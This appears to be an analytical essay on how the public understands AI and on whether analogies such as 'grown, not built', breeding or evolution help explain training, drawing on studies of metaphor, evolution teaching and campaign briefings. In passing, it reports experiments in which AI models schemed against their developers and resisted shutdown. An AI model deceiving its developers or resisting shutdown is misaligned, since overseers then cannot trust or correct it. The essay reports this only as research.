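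Few people compare AI to plants or animals. A type that the researchers call "lifeform", which includes plants and ecosystems, accounts for 229 answers, and animals account for 210, or about 2 per cent each. None of the 20 types is about evolution, farming or breeding. In the examples that Cheng and colleagues print, one person compares AI to a plant that uses whatever its environment provides to produce a flower or fruit, and another to a tree of knowledge that is "continuously growing". The animal examples include teaching a dog tricks by rewarding it, and a tame wolf that might turn dangerous. These people are thinking of one organism that grows or learns during its life. Nobody in the printed examples mentions a grower who lacks a design for the plant, or a breeder who chooses between puppies. Telling such an audience that AI is grown may only confirm a belief that chatbots keep growing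 as people use them.

The researchers also measured trust in AI. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how much people used AI explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust. The 20 metaphor types explained another 3 per cent, and scores for how human-like, warm and competent AI seemed in each metaphor explained 6 per cent more. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less. These results don't show that a metaphor creates trust, because people who already trust AI may pick flattering comparisons. Cheng and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which comes first.

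Over the period, people also became less likely to compare AI to a computer or a search engine and more likely to compare it to a teacher, friend or assistant. The share of metaphors that made AI sound human rose by 34 per cent. Calling AI "grown" corrects the belief that it is ordinary software, but by the summer of 2024 that belief was becoming less common and more people saw AI as something like a person. The analogy does not correct this second belief, and words that suggest life may strengthen it.

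### What people get wrong about natural selection

In *Understanding Natural Selection* (2009), the biologist T. Ryan Gregory reviewed the research on evolution teaching and found that many school pupils and university students misunderstand natural selection, as do some of the people who teach it. Most of the mistakes come from ways of thinking that work well in everyday life, where things change because somebody wants them to.

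The most common misunderstanding of evolution is that animals develop traits because they need them. In 1990, Beth Bishop and Charles Anderson asked American college students how cheetahs evolved the ability to run faster than 60 miles an hour if their ancestors could run only 20. A good answer is that some of the ancestors happened to run slightly faster than others, partly for genetic reasons. The faster ones caught more prey and left more young, and the same thing happened again over many generations. A typical wrong answer is that cheetahs developed the ability because they needed to run faster to catch their food, which explains why speed was useful but not where the faster cheetahs came from.

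Other people think that individual animals evolve, so that a cheetah builds up its legs by running and its cubs inherit the stronger legs. Others picture the whole species changing together, each generation a little faster than the last, and overlook the fact that slow cheetahs leave few cubs. In 2006 the psychologist Andrew Shtulman tested 42 high-school and college students on six topics in evolution, and the largest group held this last view. Their answers were about as consistent from topic to topic as those of students who understood selection, so they seemed to have a working but mistaken theory of evolution.

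The belief that things in nature have a purpose is even more deeply rooted. When the psychologist Deborah Kelemen asked young children why some rocks are pointy, they often preferred explanations based on purpose, such as that the points stop animals from sitting on them. Adults usually reject such explanations when they have time to think, but in 2013 Kelemen and two colleagues reported that even physical scientists at leading American universities accepted more of these false explanations when they had to answer quickly. People listening to a talk or scrolling through an article about AI also have little time to think.

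Surveys of the general public mostly measure whether people accept evolution, not whether they understand it. Jon Miller and colleagues report that the share of US adults who agree that humans developed from earlier species of animals reached 54 per cent in 2019, after decades in which the public was about evenly split. A person can accept this and still think that cheetahs became fast because they needed to. In a 2017 study of undergraduates taking a course in evolutionary medicine, Elizabeth Barnes and colleagues found that students who tended to explain things by their purpose learned less about natural selection, whereas accepting evolution made little difference to how much students learned. So people who accept evolution may not understand it well enough to use an analogy based on it.

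### Hearing that AI evolves

Each of these mistakes leads people to different conclusions when they hear that AI evolves. The conclusions below are inferred from what people believe about biology, not from a survey about AI.

A listener who thinks that need produces change will expect AI to acquire whatever abilities its work requires. If a chatbot keeps inventing court cases, this listener will assume it is bound to improve because lawyers need real ones. But users' needs don't in themselves change a model's weights. The fault may persist until somebody adds a tool that checks the cases, or trains the model again with data or rewards that address the problem.

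People who see purpose in evolution tend to see progress in it too, from slime to fish to humans. When they hear that AI evolves, they may conclude that it is heading for a fixed destination and that each version is better than the last. But a newer version can be worse, as when OpenAI replaced a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users with an older one. The destination isn't fixed either, because people and companies set the goals of AI development and can change them.

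A person who thinks that individuals evolve will expect the chatbot on their own phone to evolve too. Some chatbots seem to do this because they keep notes on a user and add them to later prompts, but their weights are the same for everyone. A person who pictures a whole species changing together will probably think of "AI" as one thing, and may suppose that when one company corrects a fault, every chatbot loses it.

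Some of these mistakes about biology are close to the truth about training. People who think that need produces mutations are wrong about evolution, but training does change a model in the direction its task demands. Similarly, the mistaken idea that a cheetah evolves during its life resembles how a model's weights change throughout a training run. Gregory also lists the mistake of treating nature as an agent that selects, but in AI development people do select.

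A biologist who hears only that AI evolves would wrongly expect a training run to involve a population of competing models. People who understand evolution well may be misled in more ways than people who don't, because they have more correct biology to apply where it doesn't fit. Teaching an audience about evolution first therefore won't fix the analogy unless the speaker also explains which parts of evolution don't apply to AI training.

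### Darwin's pigeons and Wallace's complaint

Charles Darwin also had to explain a process without a designer to people who had never heard of such a process, and he began with breeding. The first chapter of *On the Origin of Species* (1859) is about domestic plants and animals, especially pigeons. Darwin kept every breed he could get and joined two London pigeon clubs. He described pouters, which inflate their crops, and fantails, which have thirty or even forty tail feathers where other pigeons have twelve or fourteen. An ornithologist who found such birds in the wild would have called them separate species, yet Darwin argued that they all descend from the rock pigeon. He reasoned that if fanciers could produce these differences by choosing parents, the struggle for life could do much more, given enough time.

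Darwin's readers knew about animals. A clergyman who saw the manuscript of *On the Origin of Species* advised him to write a book about pigeons alone, because everybody was interested in them.

Alfred Russel Wallace, who had thought of natural selection independently, did not like the comparison. In his 1858 essay, he argued that domestic animals are no guide to what happens in the wild, because people protect them from the struggle that wild animals face. A breed with short legs or a useless crest would soon die out if it had to look after itself. In July 1866 he wrote to Darwin that he kept meeting intelligent people who couldn't see that natural selection works without anyone directing it. He blamed the term "natural selection" and Darwin's way of illustrating it. One of his examples was the French philosopher Paul Janet, who thought Darwin had overlooked the need for thought and direction.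 Janet could see what the breeder contributed and wanted to know who did the same job in nature.

Wallace proposed that Darwin replace "natural selection" with Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest". In his own copy of the *Origin*, Wallace crossed out "natural selection" in many places and wrote Spencer's words above it. Darwin replied within days that he saw the advantages of the phrase, but complained that it couldn't be the subject of a verb, and thought his own term was too widely used to give up. He had once thought it a great advantage to connect natural with artificial selection, but admitted that he had probably exaggerated this. From the fifth edition of 1869, he used both expressions.

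"Survival of the fittest" was misunderstood too. Many people took "fittest" to mean the strongest or most ruthless, and philosophers complained that the phrase was circular, since biologists seemed to identify the fittest by seeing which ones survived. Wallace's preferred phrase no longer implied that someone was doing the selecting, but it didn't explain the mechanism. People looking for a better slogan than "grown, not built" will probably also struggle to avoid a wrong impression and explain the mechanism in a few words.

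A listener who hears AI training compared to breeding is right to imagine people at an AI company making choices, unlike the Victorian readers who imagined a chooser in nature. But the listener may overestimate how much the developers chose. A pigeon fancier could pick a bird for its tail, and a listener might suppose that developers picked each of a model's abilities in the same way, when many of those abilities surprised the people who trained it.

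### Breeding in the classroom

Teachers still often begin with breeding, as Darwin did. Gregory recommends artificial selection as an introduction, as long as the teacher also explains how it differs from natural selection. In one common exercise, students grow Wisconsin Fast Plants, members of the cabbage family that go from seed to seed in about six weeks. They count the hairs on each plant, let only the hairiest ones pollinate each other, then sow the seeds and count again. If the exercise works, the new plants are hairier on average. The students can see that no plant grew extra hairs because it needed them, and that the average rose because only the hairiest plants had offspring.

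People who have lived with dogs all their lives may not know how breeding works. Domestication was one of Shtulman's six topics, and the students with the wrong theory did no better on it than on the others. A person who thinks that species change as a whole can easily believe that wolves became tame because people treated them kindly, and that the pups inherited the tameness. If a speaker then compares AI training to breeding, this person will think of taming.

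The plant exercise also leaves out the hardest part of natural selection, which is how selection can happen without a chooser. This was Janet's difficulty, but the students don't have to explain it because they do the choosing themselves. They need a further lesson in which frost or insects determine which plants set seed. Understanding one example also doesn't always carry over to the next. In 2011 Ross Nehm and Minsu Ha reported that undergraduates explained how a species gains a trait better than how it loses one, although selection works the same way in both cases. A listener who understands how greyhounds became fast may therefore need help to apply the idea to wild cheetahs, and much more help to apply it to a language model.

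Researchers have seldom isolated the effect of the breeding example, so nobody can say with much confidence that it works better than other ways to teach natural selection. There is good evidence that a plain account of the mechanism can work. In 2014 Kelemen and colleagues read children aged five to eight a picture book that explained the process one step at a time, with no breeder in it. The book was about pilosas, imaginary animals that catch insects with their trunks. When the weather changes, the insects move into narrow underground tunnels. Pilosas with thin trunks can still reach them and have more babies, while most of those with thick trunks die young. After many generations, nearly all pilosas have thin trunks. After hearing the story, many of the children could explain how a different imaginary animal had changed, and they still could three months later.

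## Experiments on whether analogies and wording change understanding or opinion

Kelemen's team showed that their picture book worked by questioning children before and after reading it, and again three months later. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of the growing, breeding or evolution analogy for AI. In the nearest experiments, most of which measured opinion, researchers either changed something else about a text on AI, such as how human the system sounded, or tested metaphors for other subjects.

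### Whether it matters if AI "thinks"

Critics often complain that verbs such as "think" and "decide" mislead readers about AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such wording changes people's views. Between January and May 2026 they collected 900 responses from people in the United States with no training in computer science or AI. They kept 815 and excluded the rest, mainly because the person had correctly answered fewer than seven of nine questions about the reading.

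Each participant read seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published articles. Some read about language models and others about recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films or products. Each text came in a human-like and a plain version. For example, the human-like version says nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", where the plain version has "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers also changed who acts, so that recommendation systems influence what people buy in one version and companies use the systems to do so in the other. A fifth group read unedited warnings about the disasters AI might cause.

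Before and after reading, participants said who was to blame when AI caused harm, whether humans might lose control of it, and whether it would replace doctors, teachers and other experts. They also said whether safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. To isolate the effect of the wording, Hou and colleagues subtracted the average change among readers of the plain version from the average change among readers of the human-like one.

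They reported the results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the ratio of two probabilities:

BF = p(data, if there is an effect) / p(data, if there is none)

A Bayes factor of 5 means that the results are five times as probable if the wording has an effect as if it has none. A factor of 1/5 means the reverse. A non-significant result in an ordinary test can't show whether there is no effect or too little data, but a Bayes factor can. By the usual convention, a factor below 3 in either direction is inconclusive, above 3 is moderate evidence and above 10 is strong.

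| Outcome | Human-like against plain wording | Before and after the danger text |
|---|---|---|
| Users' responsibility for harm | 6.67 for no effect | 4.83 for no change |
| Developers' responsibility | 6.36 for no effect | 3.27 for no change |
| The AI system's own responsibility | 7.32 for no effect | 2.21 for no change |
| Humans losing control | 7.14 for no effect | 1.47 for no change |
| AI as good as doctors | 4.93 for no effect | 2.25 for no change |
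| Preferring AI to a doctor | 6.19 for no effect | 1.25 for no change |
| AI as good as teachers | 1.78 for no effect | 1.80 for no change |
| Preferring AI to a teacher | 5.87 for no effect | 1.41 for no change |
| AI replacing experts | 4.90 for no effect | 2.60 for a change |
| AI replacing human company | 3.82 for no effect | 1.94 for no change |
| The six replacement questions combined | 9.17 for no effect | 7.01 for no change |
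| Whether safety testing works | 7.96 for no effect | 36.87 for a change |
| AI's effect on society | 8.21 for no effect | 147,324 for a change |

The figures for wording combine the two kinds of AI. The results favour no effect for twelve of the thirteen outcomes and are inconclusive for the question about teachers. If someone initially thought an effect and no effect were equally likely, the factor of 8.21 for AI's effect on society would raise the probability of no effect from 50 per cent to 89 per cent (8.21/9.21). The factor of 1.78 would raise it only to 64 per cent.

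None of the factors for wording reaches 10, and their size depends on how large an effect the researchers expected. Hou and colleagues assumed that a meaningful effect would be about an eighth of the answer scale, or half a point on a five-point scale. On that assumption, seven of the thirteen outcomes favoured no effect for language models alone, and ten did for recommendation systems. When they halved the expected effect, only two outcomes for language models and three for recommendation systems still favoured no effect, though none of the others came to favour an effect. The experiment is therefore decent evidence against large effects of wording but weak evidence against small ones.

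Readers in this experiment ranked the responsibility of users, developers and AI systems in much the same way whichever version they had read. This only indirectly tests the complaint that people blame companies less when writers make AI the subject of the sentence. The wording changed in the articles, not in the descriptions of the accidents, and no article said that AI "evolved".

### What the danger text changed

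A single reading can shift opinions. After the danger text, readers' rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, while it rose slightly after every other text. Their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points, while it rose by 0.13 to 0.27 points in the other groups.

The danger text may also have affected how readers felt about losing control of AI, although the table suggests otherwise. Participants answered different questions on this topic before and after reading. The earlier statements were mild, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, while one of the later ones was that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in all five groups, probably because the later statements were harder to accept, but it fell by only 0.14 points after the danger text, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 after the others. The published factor compares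 the danger group only with itself, so it doesn't reflect this difference between groups.

Before and after reading, participants also described a conversation between a person and a chatbot, and an AI model counted the human-like phrases they used. Hou and colleagues report strong evidence that people used more such phrases after the danger text. This result needs caution, because one version of their paper gives the Bayes factor as 2,671 and another as 2.671, and the appendix tables don't include it. The larger figure would be overwhelming evidence, but the smaller one is inconclusive by the researchers' own standard. The neighbouring figures have three decimal places, which suggests the smaller one is right. Either way, there was only weak evidence on whether human-like wording made people write this way.

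Hou and colleagues suggest that the content of a text may matter more than its style. That seems plausible, but it doesn't settle how the growing analogy affects readers, because the analogy is partly content. Saying that AI is grown implies that nobody designed the result in detail, while replacing "processes" with "thinks" adds little information. Participants in both language-model groups read that nobody fully understands the models, so the experiment couldn't measure the effect of that claim.

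The study also did not measure whether people understood AI. The researchers used nine questions about the reading to screen out careless participants, and some could be answered from memory, such as which type of neural network language models use. They excluded 25 of the 200 people who read the human-like text about language models and 38 of the 200 who read the plain one. This might hint that the human-like text was easier to follow, but a gap of that size could be chance, and the two groups that read about recommendation systems lost almost the same number of people, nine and ten.

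In an earlier experiment on trust, Inie, Bender and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people descriptions of two invented AI products, written in either human-like or plain language. One of the four kinds of human-like wording was "biological metaphors"; the others presented a system as thinking, acting or communicating. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the human-like descriptions. But trust is different from understanding, and a biological word in a product description explains much less than an account of how developers grow or breed a model.

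Some descriptions of AI do shift opinion. In a nationally representative US survey, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues found that people supported AI more after reading about it as social progress than as a Pandora's box (*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*). Unlike those descriptions, the word "grown" doesn't imply that AI is good or bad, so its effect probably depends on whether the speaker goes on to talk about something harmless, such as growing tomatoes, or about extinction.

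### Beasts, viruses and bathtubs

In the best-known experiment on metaphor and opinion, from 2011, the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had participants read a report on crime in an imaginary city. One version called crime a beast and another called it a virus, but the crime figures were the same in every version. The share of participants who proposed tougher enforcement was nearly 20 percentage points higher with the beast version than with the virus version. When asked what had influenced them, most participants pointed to the figures, and hardly anyone mentioned the metaphor.

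In 2014, Gerard Steen and two colleagues repeated the test in four experiments and found no effect of the metaphor. They added a version without either metaphor, and in two of the experiments they asked people for their views before reading. People favoured enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever version they saw. A researcher who hadn't asked for their views beforehand could mistake the effect of reading about crime for an effect of the metaphor.

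Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with new data that again showed the effect. They argued that public opinion about crime changes and that researchers have to adjust their measures accordingly. Both teams may be right about their own data, but the effect depends so much on the details of the test that it is a weak basis for predicting how one word will affect opinions about AI.

A 2002 meta-analysis by Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard, which pooled the results of many experiments, also found that metaphorical messages were slightly more persuasive than literal ones, with a correlation of about 0.07. If half of all readers agreed with a message, that would mean roughly 53 or 54 per cent of those who read the metaphor and 46 or 47 per cent of those who read the literal version. The effect was larger in some conditions, for instance when the metaphor was new and people already knew the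 subject, but most people hearing about AI training don't know the subject.

Whether an analogy changes people's understanding depends on what they have to work out. Gentner and Gentner's students gave different answers about electric circuits depending on whether they had learned to compare electricity to water or to crowds. In 2013, Sophie Guy and colleagues compared the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere to the water in a bathtub. The level rises as long as water enters faster than it drains, so turning the tap down a little doesn't stop the rise. People who had read the comparison were better at estimating how far emissions would have to fall, probably because baths are familiar and the question depended on the relation that the comparison explains.

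Other metaphors helped less in an experiment with 510 people on the greenhouse effect, carbon footprints and greenwashing. Some made readers feel that they understood the text slightly better, but none improved their comprehension. This false sense of understanding is a particular danger with "grown, not built", because the phrase is short and easy to picture. If a listener says that AI finally makes sense, the speaker still needs to check by asking a question that the listener could get wrong.

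### Explanations of AI that people have tested

The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to communicate about social issues, tested seven metaphors for AI in interviews with 50 people in December 2022, according to its methods supplement to *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). The metaphors compared AI to an amplifier, steroids, a telescope, a film plot, a credit score, a rigged game and a saw that cuts grooves. They mostly explained how AI picks up prejudices from its data and strengthens them, and none was about growing, breeding or evolution.

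FrameWorks also tried to measure understanding directly. In a pilot survey, 250 people rated nine statements about AI, read one of five short definitions, and rated the statements again. Their scores improved, and FrameWorks concluded that reading a definition of AI as a process for finding patterns in data is enough to improve understanding. But every participant read a definition, so there was no comparison with people who just answered twice. The definitions mentioned patterns in large amounts of data, and one of the statements was that AI is designed to search for patterns in data, so the test overlapped with what participants had just read. Another statement, that AI can develop a consciousness, has no agreed answer. Only 21 per cent of participants said their understanding had changed.

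The FrameWorks Institute's three larger surveys, with 7,867 American adults in total, each included a control group that read nothing. According to the institute's brief on the research, people who read about the human work behind AI were less likely to think that AI doesn't need humans to function. The recommended explanation mentions the people who choose and clean the data, design the program, check that it works and interpret the results. Speakers who use the growing analogy can add these facts in two or three sentences.

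The interviews and focus groups also show that an explanation can calm people for a poor reason. Some participants said that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over. When the researchers told them that AI isn't conscious, they seemed reassured and began to describe it as a technology that humans can control. But whether people can control a machine doesn't depend on whether it is conscious. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) describes a related misconception she meets in her work for the campaign group ControlAI, that a system must be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. FrameWorks wanted to turn people's attention from takeover to bias, while ControlAI wants lawmakers to worry about extinction. The two groups would therefore disagree about whether the participants' change of mind was an improvement, but both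 could have asked people why they had changed their minds.

Some teachers let people build a language model themselves instead of explaining it with analogies. At the Australian National University, about 400 people, many of them senior public servants, have taken part in the activities described in *LLMs Unplugged* (2026). They make a very simple language model by hand, recording which word follows which in a text, and then use it to generate new sentences. Participants consistently say this gives them a new picture of how language models work. The organisers acknowledge that they haven't tested this or compared participants with a control group.

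In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, Nicolas Pope and Matti Tedre (2026) had 162 students in an introductory programming course train a small language model in a web browser. Before and after, the students explained why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange output. Their explanations shifted from treating the model like a person towards describing the data and how the model works. This measures understanding, because some explanations are better than others. The students had chosen to study programming, though, and thinking about the same question twice may account for part of the improvement. Still, the result shows that a short lesson about training can change how people explain a model's mistakes, and analogies should have to pass the same kind of test.

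### Messages that people find compelling

Campaigners run their own tests, usually to find out which message will make people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

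This method separates messages better than asking people to rate each one, because people tend to rate everything highly. But it shows only how strong each message is compared with the others, not how many people it would persuade. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but they didn't observe whether anyone did, or ask what people understood about AI. The theme of a message mattered more than its style, such as telling a story or appealing to consensus, which fits Hou and colleagues' suggestion about content.

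An older, more informal poll included two arguments related to the growing and evolution analogies. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), about 570 Americans in four rounds estimated how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or take away most of humanity's power. They then read one of eleven arguments and estimated again. In the main round of 500 people, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent kept it the same. On average, estimates rose by about 1.3 per cent. An argument that AI would be like a second intelligent species raised estimates more than one about AI systems being black boxes.

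That comparison is weak evidence for either analogy. If the arguments were spread evenly, about 45 people read each one, and roughly nine of them raised their estimates while seven lowered them, so the order could easily differ in another poll. One of the eleven arguments was a control, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates. Evidently people can find an argument compelling for reasons that have little to do with whether it supports its conclusion.

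In the first round, which also gave counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimate and only seven raised it. A speaker who tells an audience that AI is grown and then mentions how much researchers can now read inside a model might see a similar reversal. The audience would be less worried despite knowing more, so a campaigner who measured only worry would count the fuller explanation as a failure.

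### What the briefings in Parliament can show

The best-documented use of the growing analogy is in briefings to UK lawmakers. Between late 2024 and May 2025, García Martínez briefed more than 70 members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. She recommends "AI is grown, not built" as an example of a memorable argument. She writes that lawmakers have to be able to explain to constituents and colleagues why they support a campaign, and that they won't do so if they can't remember the reasons. One in three of those she met agreed to support ControlAI's campaign, which calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems and describes AI as an extinction risk.

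This is an impressive result for the campaign, since the MPs and parliamentary staffers who first saw ControlAI's statement had said nobody would sign it with the word "extinction" in it. But the result shows little about the effect of the analogy, because García Martínez describes using many other materials and arguments in the briefings, which typically lasted 45 minutes. She showed lawmakers the list of Nobel laureates and company heads who had signed a 2023 warning about extinction, along with newspaper articles and opinion polls. She compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which have to meet safety standards before the public can use them, and described experiments in which AI models had schemed against their developers. ControlAI had no comparison group that heard everything except the analogy, and the lawmakers who accepted an invitation were probably more open to the subject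 than those who ignored it.

The emphasis on famous signatories contrasts with AI Impacts' finding that an argument from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates. One reader suggested that people who started with a higher figure may have lowered it because the argument mentioned, for example, experts who put the risk of extinction at 5 per cent. A list of names contains no such figure, and lawmakers may also care more than most people about who else has signed.

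By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings and the campaign had more than 100 supporters. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026), she explains that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win. Once there were 40 or 50, supporters introduced her to colleagues and others found it easier to join. Constituents were also emailing their representatives, and sexualised deepfakes had made the harms of AI harder to ignore. Because so many things affected support, nobody can calculate how many supporters any single phrase won. Comparing support before and after ControlAI started using a phrase would mostly measure the campaign's growing momentum.

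García Martínez reports in her update that lawmakers were very surprised to learn that no engineer had programmed AI systems to deceive people or resist being shut down. If she is right, they held the belief that the phrase "grown, not built" is meant to correct, which helps the case for the analogy. But she also treats a public statement of support as "a tangible, verifiable signal that they understand the issue", and that doesn't follow. A lawmaker may sign because a trusted colleague has signed, and may repeat the phrase without being able to say what was grown or how.

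ControlAI could test the phrase by choosing at random which briefings include it. But with 70 lawmakers in each group and about a third of them supporting the campaign, the two groups' rates of support could easily differ by 15 percentage points by chance.

### What a direct test would take

A test of the three analogies would need at least five groups. Three would read explanations of training, each based on a different analogy (growing, breeding or evolution). A fourth would read the same facts without an analogy, and a fifth would read something unrelated. The fourth group matters most because an explanation with an analogy usually also contains plain statements about training, and those statements alone may cause any change in understanding or opinion.

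Participants would then answer questions with known answers, preferably about situations the text hadn't mentioned. Some questions should check for the mistakes that each analogy might lead to. For example, readers of the evolution text might be asked whether rival models compete during a training run. Separate questions would cover worry and trust, and a second round some weeks later would show what people remembered.

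An experiment with small groups would miss a modest improvement in understanding. In the Searchlight survey, 28 per cent of Americans knew how a chatbot produces its answers. Researchers would need about 340 people in each of five groups, or 1,700 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 38 per cent by the usual statistical standard. That is roughly twice as many people as Hou and colleagues had. Researchers would need about 1,300 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 33 per cent.
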